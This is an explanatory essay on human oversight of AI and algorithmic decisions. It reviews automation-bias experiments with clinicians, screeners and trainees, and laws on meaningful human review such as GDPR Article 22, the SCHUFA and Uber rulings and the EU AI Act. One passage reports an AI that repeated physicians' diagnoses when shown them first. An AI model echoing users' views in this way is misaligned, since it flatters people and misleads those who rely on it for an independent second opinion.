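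In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests that some might have followed the advice even if they had recognised the bias. But the interviewees had volunteered and may not have been typical.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice from a language model

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All could consult advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of the six written cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the nerves and muscles. The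 AI suggested ALS instead and cited a test result the physicians had never received.

The researchers had planted that error. Half the physicians received accurate suggestions in all six cases, and the other half received errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these scores weight all six cases equally, and the advice helped both groups equally in the three cases where both received accurate suggestions, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

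All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. The course did not fully protect them from flawed advice, but because everyone took it, the trial cannot show how much it helped. Nor can it show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI, because both groups had access to it.

Following the machine can also be the right choice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those (79 per cent). Checking which answers were correct suggests that the switching was not mere deference.

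The recommendation was correct in 379 of the 395 cases where clinicians accepted it and wrong in the other 16. They rejected it 104 times and were right in 33 of those cases, so the recommendation must have been wrong in all 33. In the other 71 rejections the clinician's final answer was wrong, and the AI may have been right or wrong. These numbers set limits on how well the clinicians chose:

- They accepted at least 379 of 450 correct recommendations, or 84 per cent.
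- They accepted at most 16 of 49 wrong recommendations, or 33 per cent.

The clinicians therefore distinguished good advice from bad, even though they usually deferred. The calculation leaves out cases where a clinician's first diagnosis matched a wrong recommendation, because no disagreement prompted the clinician to reconsider.

### Rare errors

Reviewers of a good system rarely see an error, which makes each error easier to miss. Psychologists first measured this effect in visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, much like an airport screener checking X-rays of bags, and varied how often a tool was present. The table applies their results to 1,000 images.

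| Share of images containing a tool | Tools in 1,000 images | Share of tools missed | Tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

This is the low-prevalence effect. People who almost never find a target become more willing to answer that nothing is there, which saves time and is nearly always correct. The total number of missed tools still falls as tools become rarer, so a more accurate system can leave fewer errors uncaught even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of them. But an organisation cannot assume that a reviewer who caught 93 per cent of a poor system's errors will catch the same share of a better one's.

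The exact percentages may not apply to office work, because noticing that a payment is unjust or that a fact is missing from a file is different from finding a shape in a picture. But the reason for the effect seems likely to carry over, since an official who has approved 500 correct outputs in a row also has good grounds to expect the next one to be correct.

### A long run of correct outputs

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers in a flight simulation steer, manage fuel and watch an automated system meant to detect engine faults. The volunteers caught 33 per cent of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82 per cent when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the system caught nearly all the faults it missed.

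The last result supports the workload condition. People could detect the faults, but they stopped looking when they had other tasks to attend to and the machine behaved predictably. The volunteers were not professional pilots, and they knew they were in no danger in the simulator.

Radiologists showed a large effect after a much shorter run of correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

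| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who tested them only on such cases might have concluded that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced to give the correct rating, though they still rated more than half of those cases incorrectly.

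All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of starting with correct advice from the effect of receiving advice at all. The product was also simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. They may behave differently with a tool they have used for years.

### People who may adjust an algorithm's estimate

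Organisations often add a human monitor to make an automated decision more acceptable as well as more accurate. Sele and Chugunova tested both effects and summarise their study in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers had matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost the same.

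Students who could not adjust the estimate they received chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Letting students adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than estimates with small ones, and when they did adjust those with large errors, they tended to change them less.

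Someone who sees only a short profile has little way to tell that an estimate is badly wrong. In Allegheny County, by contrast, trained staff who had the caller's allegation and the family's records overrode miscalculated scores more often than other scores. The difference suggests that being allowed to adjust the output is of little use without independent information. It is also relevant to the argument in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm.

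The students knew that the estimates were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and their predictions had no consequences for the test-takers. The experiment is still a warning to any agency that reassures people that "a human makes the final decision", because that promise can increase trust in a system without improving its results.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

A popular remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's. Reviewers who have already examined the evidence are expected to compare it with the output instead of starting from the output. Psychologists call a step like this cognitive forcing. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it works.

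Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers catch a system's errors in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system that had supposedly been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The system was right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In those last ten cases, the researchers also paired the sound with the wrong picture as a further sign that something had failed.

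Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent. Because the AI was always wrong, participants could have got every answer right by contradicting it.

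The answers this group gave before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, but their final accuracy fell because they changed their minds. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses also fell faster than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system. This is close to the deference condition, since a person can examine the evidence, reach the right answer and still regard the system's output as more authoritative.

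Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

The reversal in the last block is weak evidence that judging first is harmful. Each group had only 24 people, and the mismatched sound and picture make that block hard to interpret. The experiment also used only one laboratory task, with no patient to examine.

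Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, obtained the opposite result with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Of the 240 who enrolled, 80 made their own choice before seeing AI advice, 80 saw the advice first and 80 worked without AI. For each of 12 classroom situations, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Yan drafted the advice with GPT-4 and edited it so that half of each person's recommendations matched an expert panel's answer and half contained a plausible mistake. In one situation, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that her silence showed a lack of engagement.

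Trainees who made their own judgement before seeing the advice resisted the mistakes better. Their odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.9 times those of trainees who saw the advice first. For example, if trainees who saw the advice first got 40 per cent of answers right, those who judged first would get about 56 per cent right.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. The trainee could go back to the description, find the notes and finished work, and see that the advice had ignored them. A physician who hears a faint murmur can't easily check that impression, and the AI answers only "normal". Yan also required participants to give a reason with their answer, which may have made them examine the evidence more closely. These explanations fit both results, but neither experiment tested them.

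### When judging first costs more than it saves

Judging a case before seeing the advice may make people more likely to reject advice that is right. In Yan's experiment, when the advice was good, the odds of a correct answer were 0.82 times as high for trainees who judged first as for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from a considerable loss to a slight gain. Even a modest loss would matter when most advice is good, because it would apply to most cases.

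Suppose judging first raises accuracy by *g* when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *l* when the advice is right. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the average gain from judging first is

*eg* − (1 − *e*)*l*.

The gain is positive only if *e* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). In the example above, *g* is 16 percentage points. If 70 per cent of answers were right after good advice, an odds ratio of 0.82 would lower this to about 66 per cent, so *l* is about 4 points. Judging first would then improve average accuracy only if more than about one recommendation in five were wrong. These starting percentages are assumptions, and the true loss could be zero. A remedy that works in an experiment where 50 per cent of the advice is wrong might therefore not improve average accuracy in an office where 2 per cent is wrong. An organisation might still want it if missing an error does much more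 harm than wrongly changing a correct output.

According to Bihorac, Everett and colleagues had 70 physicians licensed in the United States give their opinion either before or after seeing an AI's. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those who gave their own first averaged 82 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The order did affect the AI's answers, which included all three of the physician's possible diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them and 3 per cent of the time when it answered first.

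If a physician tells a chatbot her diagnosis before asking for a second opinion, the chatbot may therefore just repeat it. She can prevent this by recording her diagnosis where the chatbot cannot read it.

Working alone first might also protect the skill that a reviewer needs. In a preprint that Bihorac summarises, Fan and colleagues gave some medical students an AI that answered questions and others an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after losing the tools, 24.6 per cent of students who had started with the reasoning prompts solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4 per cent of those who could get answers from the start. Students who had worked without AI did worst, at 9 per cent, so the trial does not support leaving trainees to struggle unaided. The result comes from one case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students who began the trial.

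### Explaining the output

The experiments provide little evidence that explanations help reviewers detect bad reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore their accuracy, according to Bihorac. The highlighting shows which areas the model used, but the clinician still has to know why using them was a mistake. Explanations also had no effect on trust in the experiment with Dutch police officers.

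Fluent explanations can make a system's errors harder to catch. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which clinicians and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, explanations from a language model increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones.

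Clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. The European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that a coherent explanation can make a wrong answer more believable therefore has some experimental support, particularly for people without relevant expertise. Agencies still have reason to disclose how a system reached its result, because the person affected may need that information to appeal and an outside expert may need it to find a faulty rule.

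Timing mattered here too, as people relied more on the AI when they saw the explanation before making their own assessment. This gives some support to having people judge first, although the experiment with heart sounds found no benefit.

### Planting errors

Airports have long used a remedy for the low-prevalence effect. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message afterwards that it was a test. This lets managers measure how many threats a screener misses, and the screener sees threats often enough to keep expecting them.

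In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways of getting laboratory volunteers to search more carefully for rare targets. Most failed, but short periods in which targets were common, with immediate feedback, helped. Volunteers continued to search more carefully for a while after targets became rare again.

An agency could adapt this to files. For example, a benefits office with 1,000 system outputs, ten of them wrong, could add 50 fictional files with known errors. Reviewers would then see 60 errors in 1,050 files, or 5.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The office would have to remove the fictional files before anyone acted on them, and pay for reviewers' time on them.

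Wolfe and colleagues concluded that rarity changes how much evidence people require before reporting a target, but not their ability to recognise one. Planted errors would thus make reviewers more willing to object, but they would also wrongly object to some correct outputs. Airport screeners can resolve a false alarm by looking at the bag again, whereas wrongly reopening a benefit claim could delay someone's rent payment.

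This evidence comes mainly from experiments in which people search images, so it best supports using planted errors when reviewers have to spot things like a wrong date or a payment based on someone else's income.

### Holding reviewers accountable

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The best-known test is reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those accountable for neither. People followed wrong instructions from the machine partly because they failed to consider other information and partly because they believed its judgment was better than theirs.

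Whether reviewers catch errors depends heavily on what they have to account for. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care more about how they reached the decision than about a particular result. People who know what the audience wants tend to go along with it.

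If the manager of a welfare office wants fewer overrides, making reviewers accountable to that manager would probably increase rubber-stamping. A reviewer who had to explain a random sample of her decisions, including approvals, to someone with no stake in the result would have more reason to examine the evidence. Lerner and Tetlock's review predates current AI, and most of the research it covers did not involve automated advice, so applying its findings to reviewers of a system's output is an inference.

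ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* describes a trial with four groups of doctors. One group is told that the doctor is solely responsible for the diagnosis, and another that the doctor and the AI share responsibility. A third is reminded of their responsibility whenever their judgment differs from the AI's, and the fourth receives no message about responsibility. The reminders may encourage doctors to check the evidence again, but because they appear only when a doctor disagrees with the AI, they could also make it easier to agree. A fairer design would also show reminders in some cases where the doctor and the AI agree.

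### Why the findings conflict

Researchers use different standards for success. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if a person with AI outperforms the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than a person alone. In the first block of their experiment, participants were less accurate than the AI. In later blocks, they were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than people working without it. A researcher could report those later results as proof that people caught errors or as proof of automation bias, depending on the standard.

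The value of human review depends on the reviewer's expertise relative to the model's. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised by the medical information service Epocrates, found that combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the model and worsened them where the model was better. Epocrates also cites a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92 per cent, while physicians who used it scored 76 per cent. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and reviewers who freely override them may lower average accuracy.

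In most experiments, the system makes errors far more often than an organisation would knowingly accept. Researchers therefore have enough errors to study, but participants also have more chances to become suspicious.

| Experiment | Share of outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues' physicians | 50% in the group with flawed advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists | None of the first ten, then 30% |
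| Schlicker and colleagues' heart sounds | 10%, 40%, 50% and 100% |
| Yan's trainee teachers | 50% |

The low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of errors if a system were wrong only once in 100 cases. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overstate how well reviewers would catch errors at work.

The task determines whether a reviewer has anything to check the output against. Participants did better when the contradictory evidence was on the page than when they had only an impression or a short profile.

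Stakes and quotas at work could lead reviewers to catch more or fewer errors than participants did in these experiments. A doctor may take more care with a living patient than with a recording, or may have less time to do so. No participant risked losing a job for overriding the system or had to sign a set number of denials each month.

Almost every experiment also needs a correct answer that the researcher knows in advance, and judgments about mercy or need may not have one. Yan came closer to testing such judgments by having an expert panel decide the best response to a classroom situation, but the panel's answer is itself a judgment.

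### What experiments have tested about workload, incentives and deference

Experiments have tested deference far more than the other two conditions. They show that wrong advice can change trained professionals' decisions, even after they have formed a correct view. The size of the effect varies widely, and the studies of Dutch officials suggest that people may defer just as readily to a human adviser.

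There is less evidence on the workload condition. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on a system. The most direct recent test is *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, once alone and once with AI, making some of the estimates under time pressure. By the study's measure, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse, because experts moved their estimates further towards the AI's.

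A percentage can move part of the way towards the system's answer, whereas an official must approve or reject a claim. The experiment therefore does not show how often hurried officials would approve a wrong output. It also tested short periods of pressure, whose effects may differ from those of months at four minutes per file. The flight simulation showed a larger effect of competing tasks, but its volunteers were monitoring a machine rather than deciding cases. No experiment described here gave reviewers hundreds of cases a day.

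Experiments have barely tested the incentive condition. The closest ones concern legal liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* asked people, including German physicians and laypeople, to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient suffered harm. The vignettes varied whether the hospital's AI recommended a standard or non-standard chemotherapy dose and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation. As the title indicates, following the AI's advice can reduce a doctor's liability. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research showing that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

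This research supports the claim that people can suffer consequences for disagreeing, but it does not show that doctors who know about those consequences override less often. To test that, researchers could give two groups of officials the same files with the same planted errors, and rank only one group by the number of cases closed. Until someone runs this experiment on people with real jobs to protect, most of what is known about the incentive condition will come from cases such as Robodebt, where managers ranked officers by the debts they raised.

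## How laws and courts tell a real human decision from a token one

Long before agencies used software, judges had to work out whether an official had really made a decision. Courts in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries apply two old rules when a statute gives a power to a particular official. She may not act under dictation, which means letting somebody else decide for her. She also may not fetter her discretion, which means committing herself to a result in advance and refusing to consider whether the case calls for a different one.

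The English High Court applied both rules in *H Lavender & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The company wanted to dig gravel on farmland in Surrey and appealed to the housing minister when the local authority refused permission. The minister's policy was not to release such land for mineral working if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister did object, so the housing minister dismissed the appeal. The court quashed his decision. It held that he could have a policy and give farming great weight, but that he had treated his colleague's objection as conclusive when the law gave the decision to him.

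A caseworker who confirms every score is in much the same position. Her agency can tell her to start from the score, but she has to be willing to depart from it if the applicant gives her a good reason. The Australian officials who cancelled jobseekers' payments without considering whether they should similarly failed to exercise their discretion.

The Lavender company could prove its case because the minister's letter gave his colleague's objection as the reason for refusing. A modern refusal letter is more likely to state that the agency considered all the circumstances, whether or not anyone did. Reasons that address what the applicant said would be better evidence of a real decision, as would earlier cases in which officials departed from the score. Winning may not change much, since a court usually sends the decision back and the official can refuse again after considering it properly.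 These rules bind public bodies, so they generally don't help someone in a dispute with an insurer or a taxi app.

### Article 22 and the incentive to add a nominal human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then protect the person's interests and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let them ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

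These rules depend on the word "solely". If a lender's software rejects loan applications by itself, the lender needs one of the exceptions and owes each applicant an explanation. If an employee clicks "confirm" before each rejection goes out, the lender can argue that it needs no exception and owes no explanation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* points out that, read literally, such laws let any nominal human involvement avoid the restrictions. The law may therefore encourage rubber-stamping, which it was meant to prevent.

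*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the practice to greenwashing. Its second example is a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a person played a role, so companies had a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that human did.

Regulators have tried to use guidance to distinguish real oversight from token oversight. European data protection authorities require oversight to be more than a "token gesture", and the UK Information Commissioner's Office holds that a decision stays within Article 22 if a person merely "rubberstamped" it. According to Green, both also warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. This test is unreliable because frequent agreement may only mean that the tool is accurate. The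 test might also lead an organisation to encourage needless overrides.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and treat the system as if it operated alone. The EDPS offers this as a safer approach, not as an interpretation of the law.

### The SCHUFA judgment

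In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with a different way around Article 22. A lender had turned down a woman after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the decisions about loans.

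If SCHUFA was right that it had not made a decision, nobody had to explain the score, since the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would use it to circumvent Article 22.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as the decision. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will repay, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. The score significantly affected applicants because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. So a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The agency then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and applicants can ask it how the score works.

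After this judgment, a bank employee's signature is a much weaker defence. The CJEU held that the automated decision had already taken place before the employee used the score, so it did not examine what the employee did with it. But the court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as an automated decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved.

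In another case, somebody would have to prove such reliance. They could compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who are nearly identical borrowers. Officers who judged each application for themselves would treat the two groups much the same, so if a bank lends to 80 per cent of those just above and 5 per cent of those just below, the score is almost certainly determining the outcome. A high refusal rate among people with very low scores would not be enough, because a loan officer who never saw the score might refuse most of them too.

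The SCHUFA judgment might not have helped the Dutch parents whose childcare benefit applications a model selected for checking. The model's score determined which applications an official examined, and the official then decided what to pay. Poland's profiles of unemployed people were closer to SCHUFA's credit scores, because they limited the help a person could receive and clerks rarely changed them.

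### The Uber rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what Uber's human reviewers had done when the company deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the procedure Uber relied on. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

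Uber told the district court that a specialised team had investigated thoroughly before each deactivation, and the court accepted this defence, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The appeal court overturned that finding on 4 April 2023, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

The appeal judges wanted proof that Uber's human review had made a difference. Uber said its staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the company did not show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and then kept or closed their accounts based on the conversation. The court held that Uber had dismissed three of the four drivers by a solely automated decision.

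The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

An interview is sensible evidence of a real decision, since it gives the reviewer information that the software did not have, but it is not conclusive. An employee could listen politely and close the account anyway, while two others might study a driver's trip records carefully and never call him. But Uber controlled the records that could have shown careful work, so it was reasonable to expect Uber to produce them. The patients who sued Cigna, by contrast, had to prove how the company had handled their claims.

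The appeal court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to refuse the three drivers any explanation. Eurofound, an EU agency on working conditions, reports that a Dutch court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply with the order to provide information.

In a newer collective claim, published in 2026 by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, WIE International alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by using software to set drivers' pay and allocate rides with no human involvement. The dispute may depend on whether these decisions affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The district court in the earlier case thought that matching a driver with a passenger did not, but a court might think differently about a system that determines a driver's whole income.

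### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing eligibility for public benefits. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Crick values such rules because they make organisations specify what oversight consists of, not just record that a person was present.

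Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Uber's two-person team is a reason for caution about this rule, because a second confirmation adds little unless each person examines the evidence.

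These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A manufacturer could show that the override works and that users understand the screen without proving that users catch mistakes. The best evidence that they do would be a trial in which the staff who will use the system review outputs containing planted errors under their normal workload. Article 14 does not expressly require such a trial. The employer would need training records, written authority for staff to override, and logs showing that staff opened the evidence before approving an output.

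An employer with all of these could still rank reviewers by the number of cases they close, because neither article mentions such targets. The Act also applies only to AI systems, so it would probably not cover a simple formula that people wrote, such as Robodebt's averaging.

### The UK's 2025 law and the parliamentary committee's report

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

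The new wording makes it harder to pass off a click as a human decision. But the Act also allows organisations to fully automate many more significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that do so must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An organisation therefore has less need for a nominal human to make its process lawful, but it may still want one to avoid these safeguards, which apply only when no person was meaningfully involved.

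By Crick's summary, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September 2026 that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory body to oversee them. None of this is law yet.

A file that contains only the final decision cannot show whether the reviewer was independent in this sense. A dated note of her own assessment, written before she saw the output, would be much better evidence. Experiments have had mixed results on whether judging first makes people more accurate, so an organisation could use such notes to prove independence without proving that its decisions had improved.

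### American laws on clinicians, insurers and employers

American legislators use many different terms for the human role in a decision. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) found bills that call for "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention". One of the weakest measures, a 2025 Virginia law, requires only some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions. Other bills exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the result, so a cursory look can become what Khan calls an "escape clause".

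The rules on health insurance are more specific. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The table lists this law alongside other laws and bills that Khan describes, with the evidence that would best show compliance.

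| Law or bill | What it requires | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 (law) | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgment | Logs of the records the doctor opened, the time spent, and reasons specific to the patient |
| Washington, 2026 (law) | A physician reviews any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit | The same logs, and a sample of denials that other physicians have judged without seeing the output |
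| Texas SB 815 (law) | Insurers may not use algorithms to deny health benefits | An inspection of what the software did in denied claims |
| California SB 947 (bill) | A person reviewing an algorithm's recommendation about a worker compiles independent evidence | Documents in the file that did not come from the algorithm |
| California SB 1011 (bill) | Workers in critical infrastructure have "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model | A working override, and records of how managers treated staff who used it |

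An insurer whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial could not plausibly claim to have met Arizona's standard, but one whose doctors spent two minutes would be harder to challenge. The Arizona law also uses the word "solely", so a doctor who glanced at a patient's history might argue that he had relied on more than the software.

Texas bans the tool's use in denials, so an inspector does not have to judge how carefully a doctor thought. The ban also rules out software that might make fewer mistakes than a hurried doctor. California's SB 947 is a useful compromise because an inspector can check fairly easily whether a file contains independent evidence.

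Few of these provisions deal with pressure from managers. An earlier version of SB 1011 would have addressed the incentive condition directly by prohibiting performance measures that might push workers to accept the model's recommendations.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's survey covers 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though Green found that none of the seven defines the term precisely. He objects to all three approaches because he thinks people are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. If so, promising human review makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer.

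Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court warned about errors and bias in such scores and said judges must use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it should then be accurate and fair enough to justify those changes.

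The court's position is slightly less contradictory than Green suggests, since a score could tip a few close cases without determining most sentences. But that requires judges to give the score only limited weight. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to attach more importance to risk than to other considerations, often without realising it.

Agencies can also describe the same tool in incompatible ways. When Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing jobseekers, it called the tool objective and precise. When critics objected, it called the result a mere "second opinion" that a person had to review.

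### The moral crumple zone

The person who signs may also take the blame when a system fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position the moral crumple zone, and Khan applies the term to workers who have to absorb responsibility for the failure. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The worker takes the public anger or legal liability, and this protects the organisation that chose the system and the company that built it.

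Green describes what happened after police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers deserved some criticism, because they could have investigated further before making an arrest, but they had not chosen to give the police such an unreliable tool.

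One response is to protect workers from liability, as California's AB 2575 would do for healthcare workers when an AI system causes harm. A complete exemption could make workers less careful, however, since experiments suggest that people check automated advice more carefully when they have to account for their accuracy. A fairer rule would match liability to real authority. A doctor who had the records, an hour and a free choice should be liable for ignoring an obvious error. If the employer allowed only ten seconds, the employer should be liable for the errors that followed.

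### Institutional review before deployment

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. The agency would first ask whether the tool violates fundamental rights. If it does, no amount of human review could make it acceptable. The agency would then consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
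|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | People decide alone |
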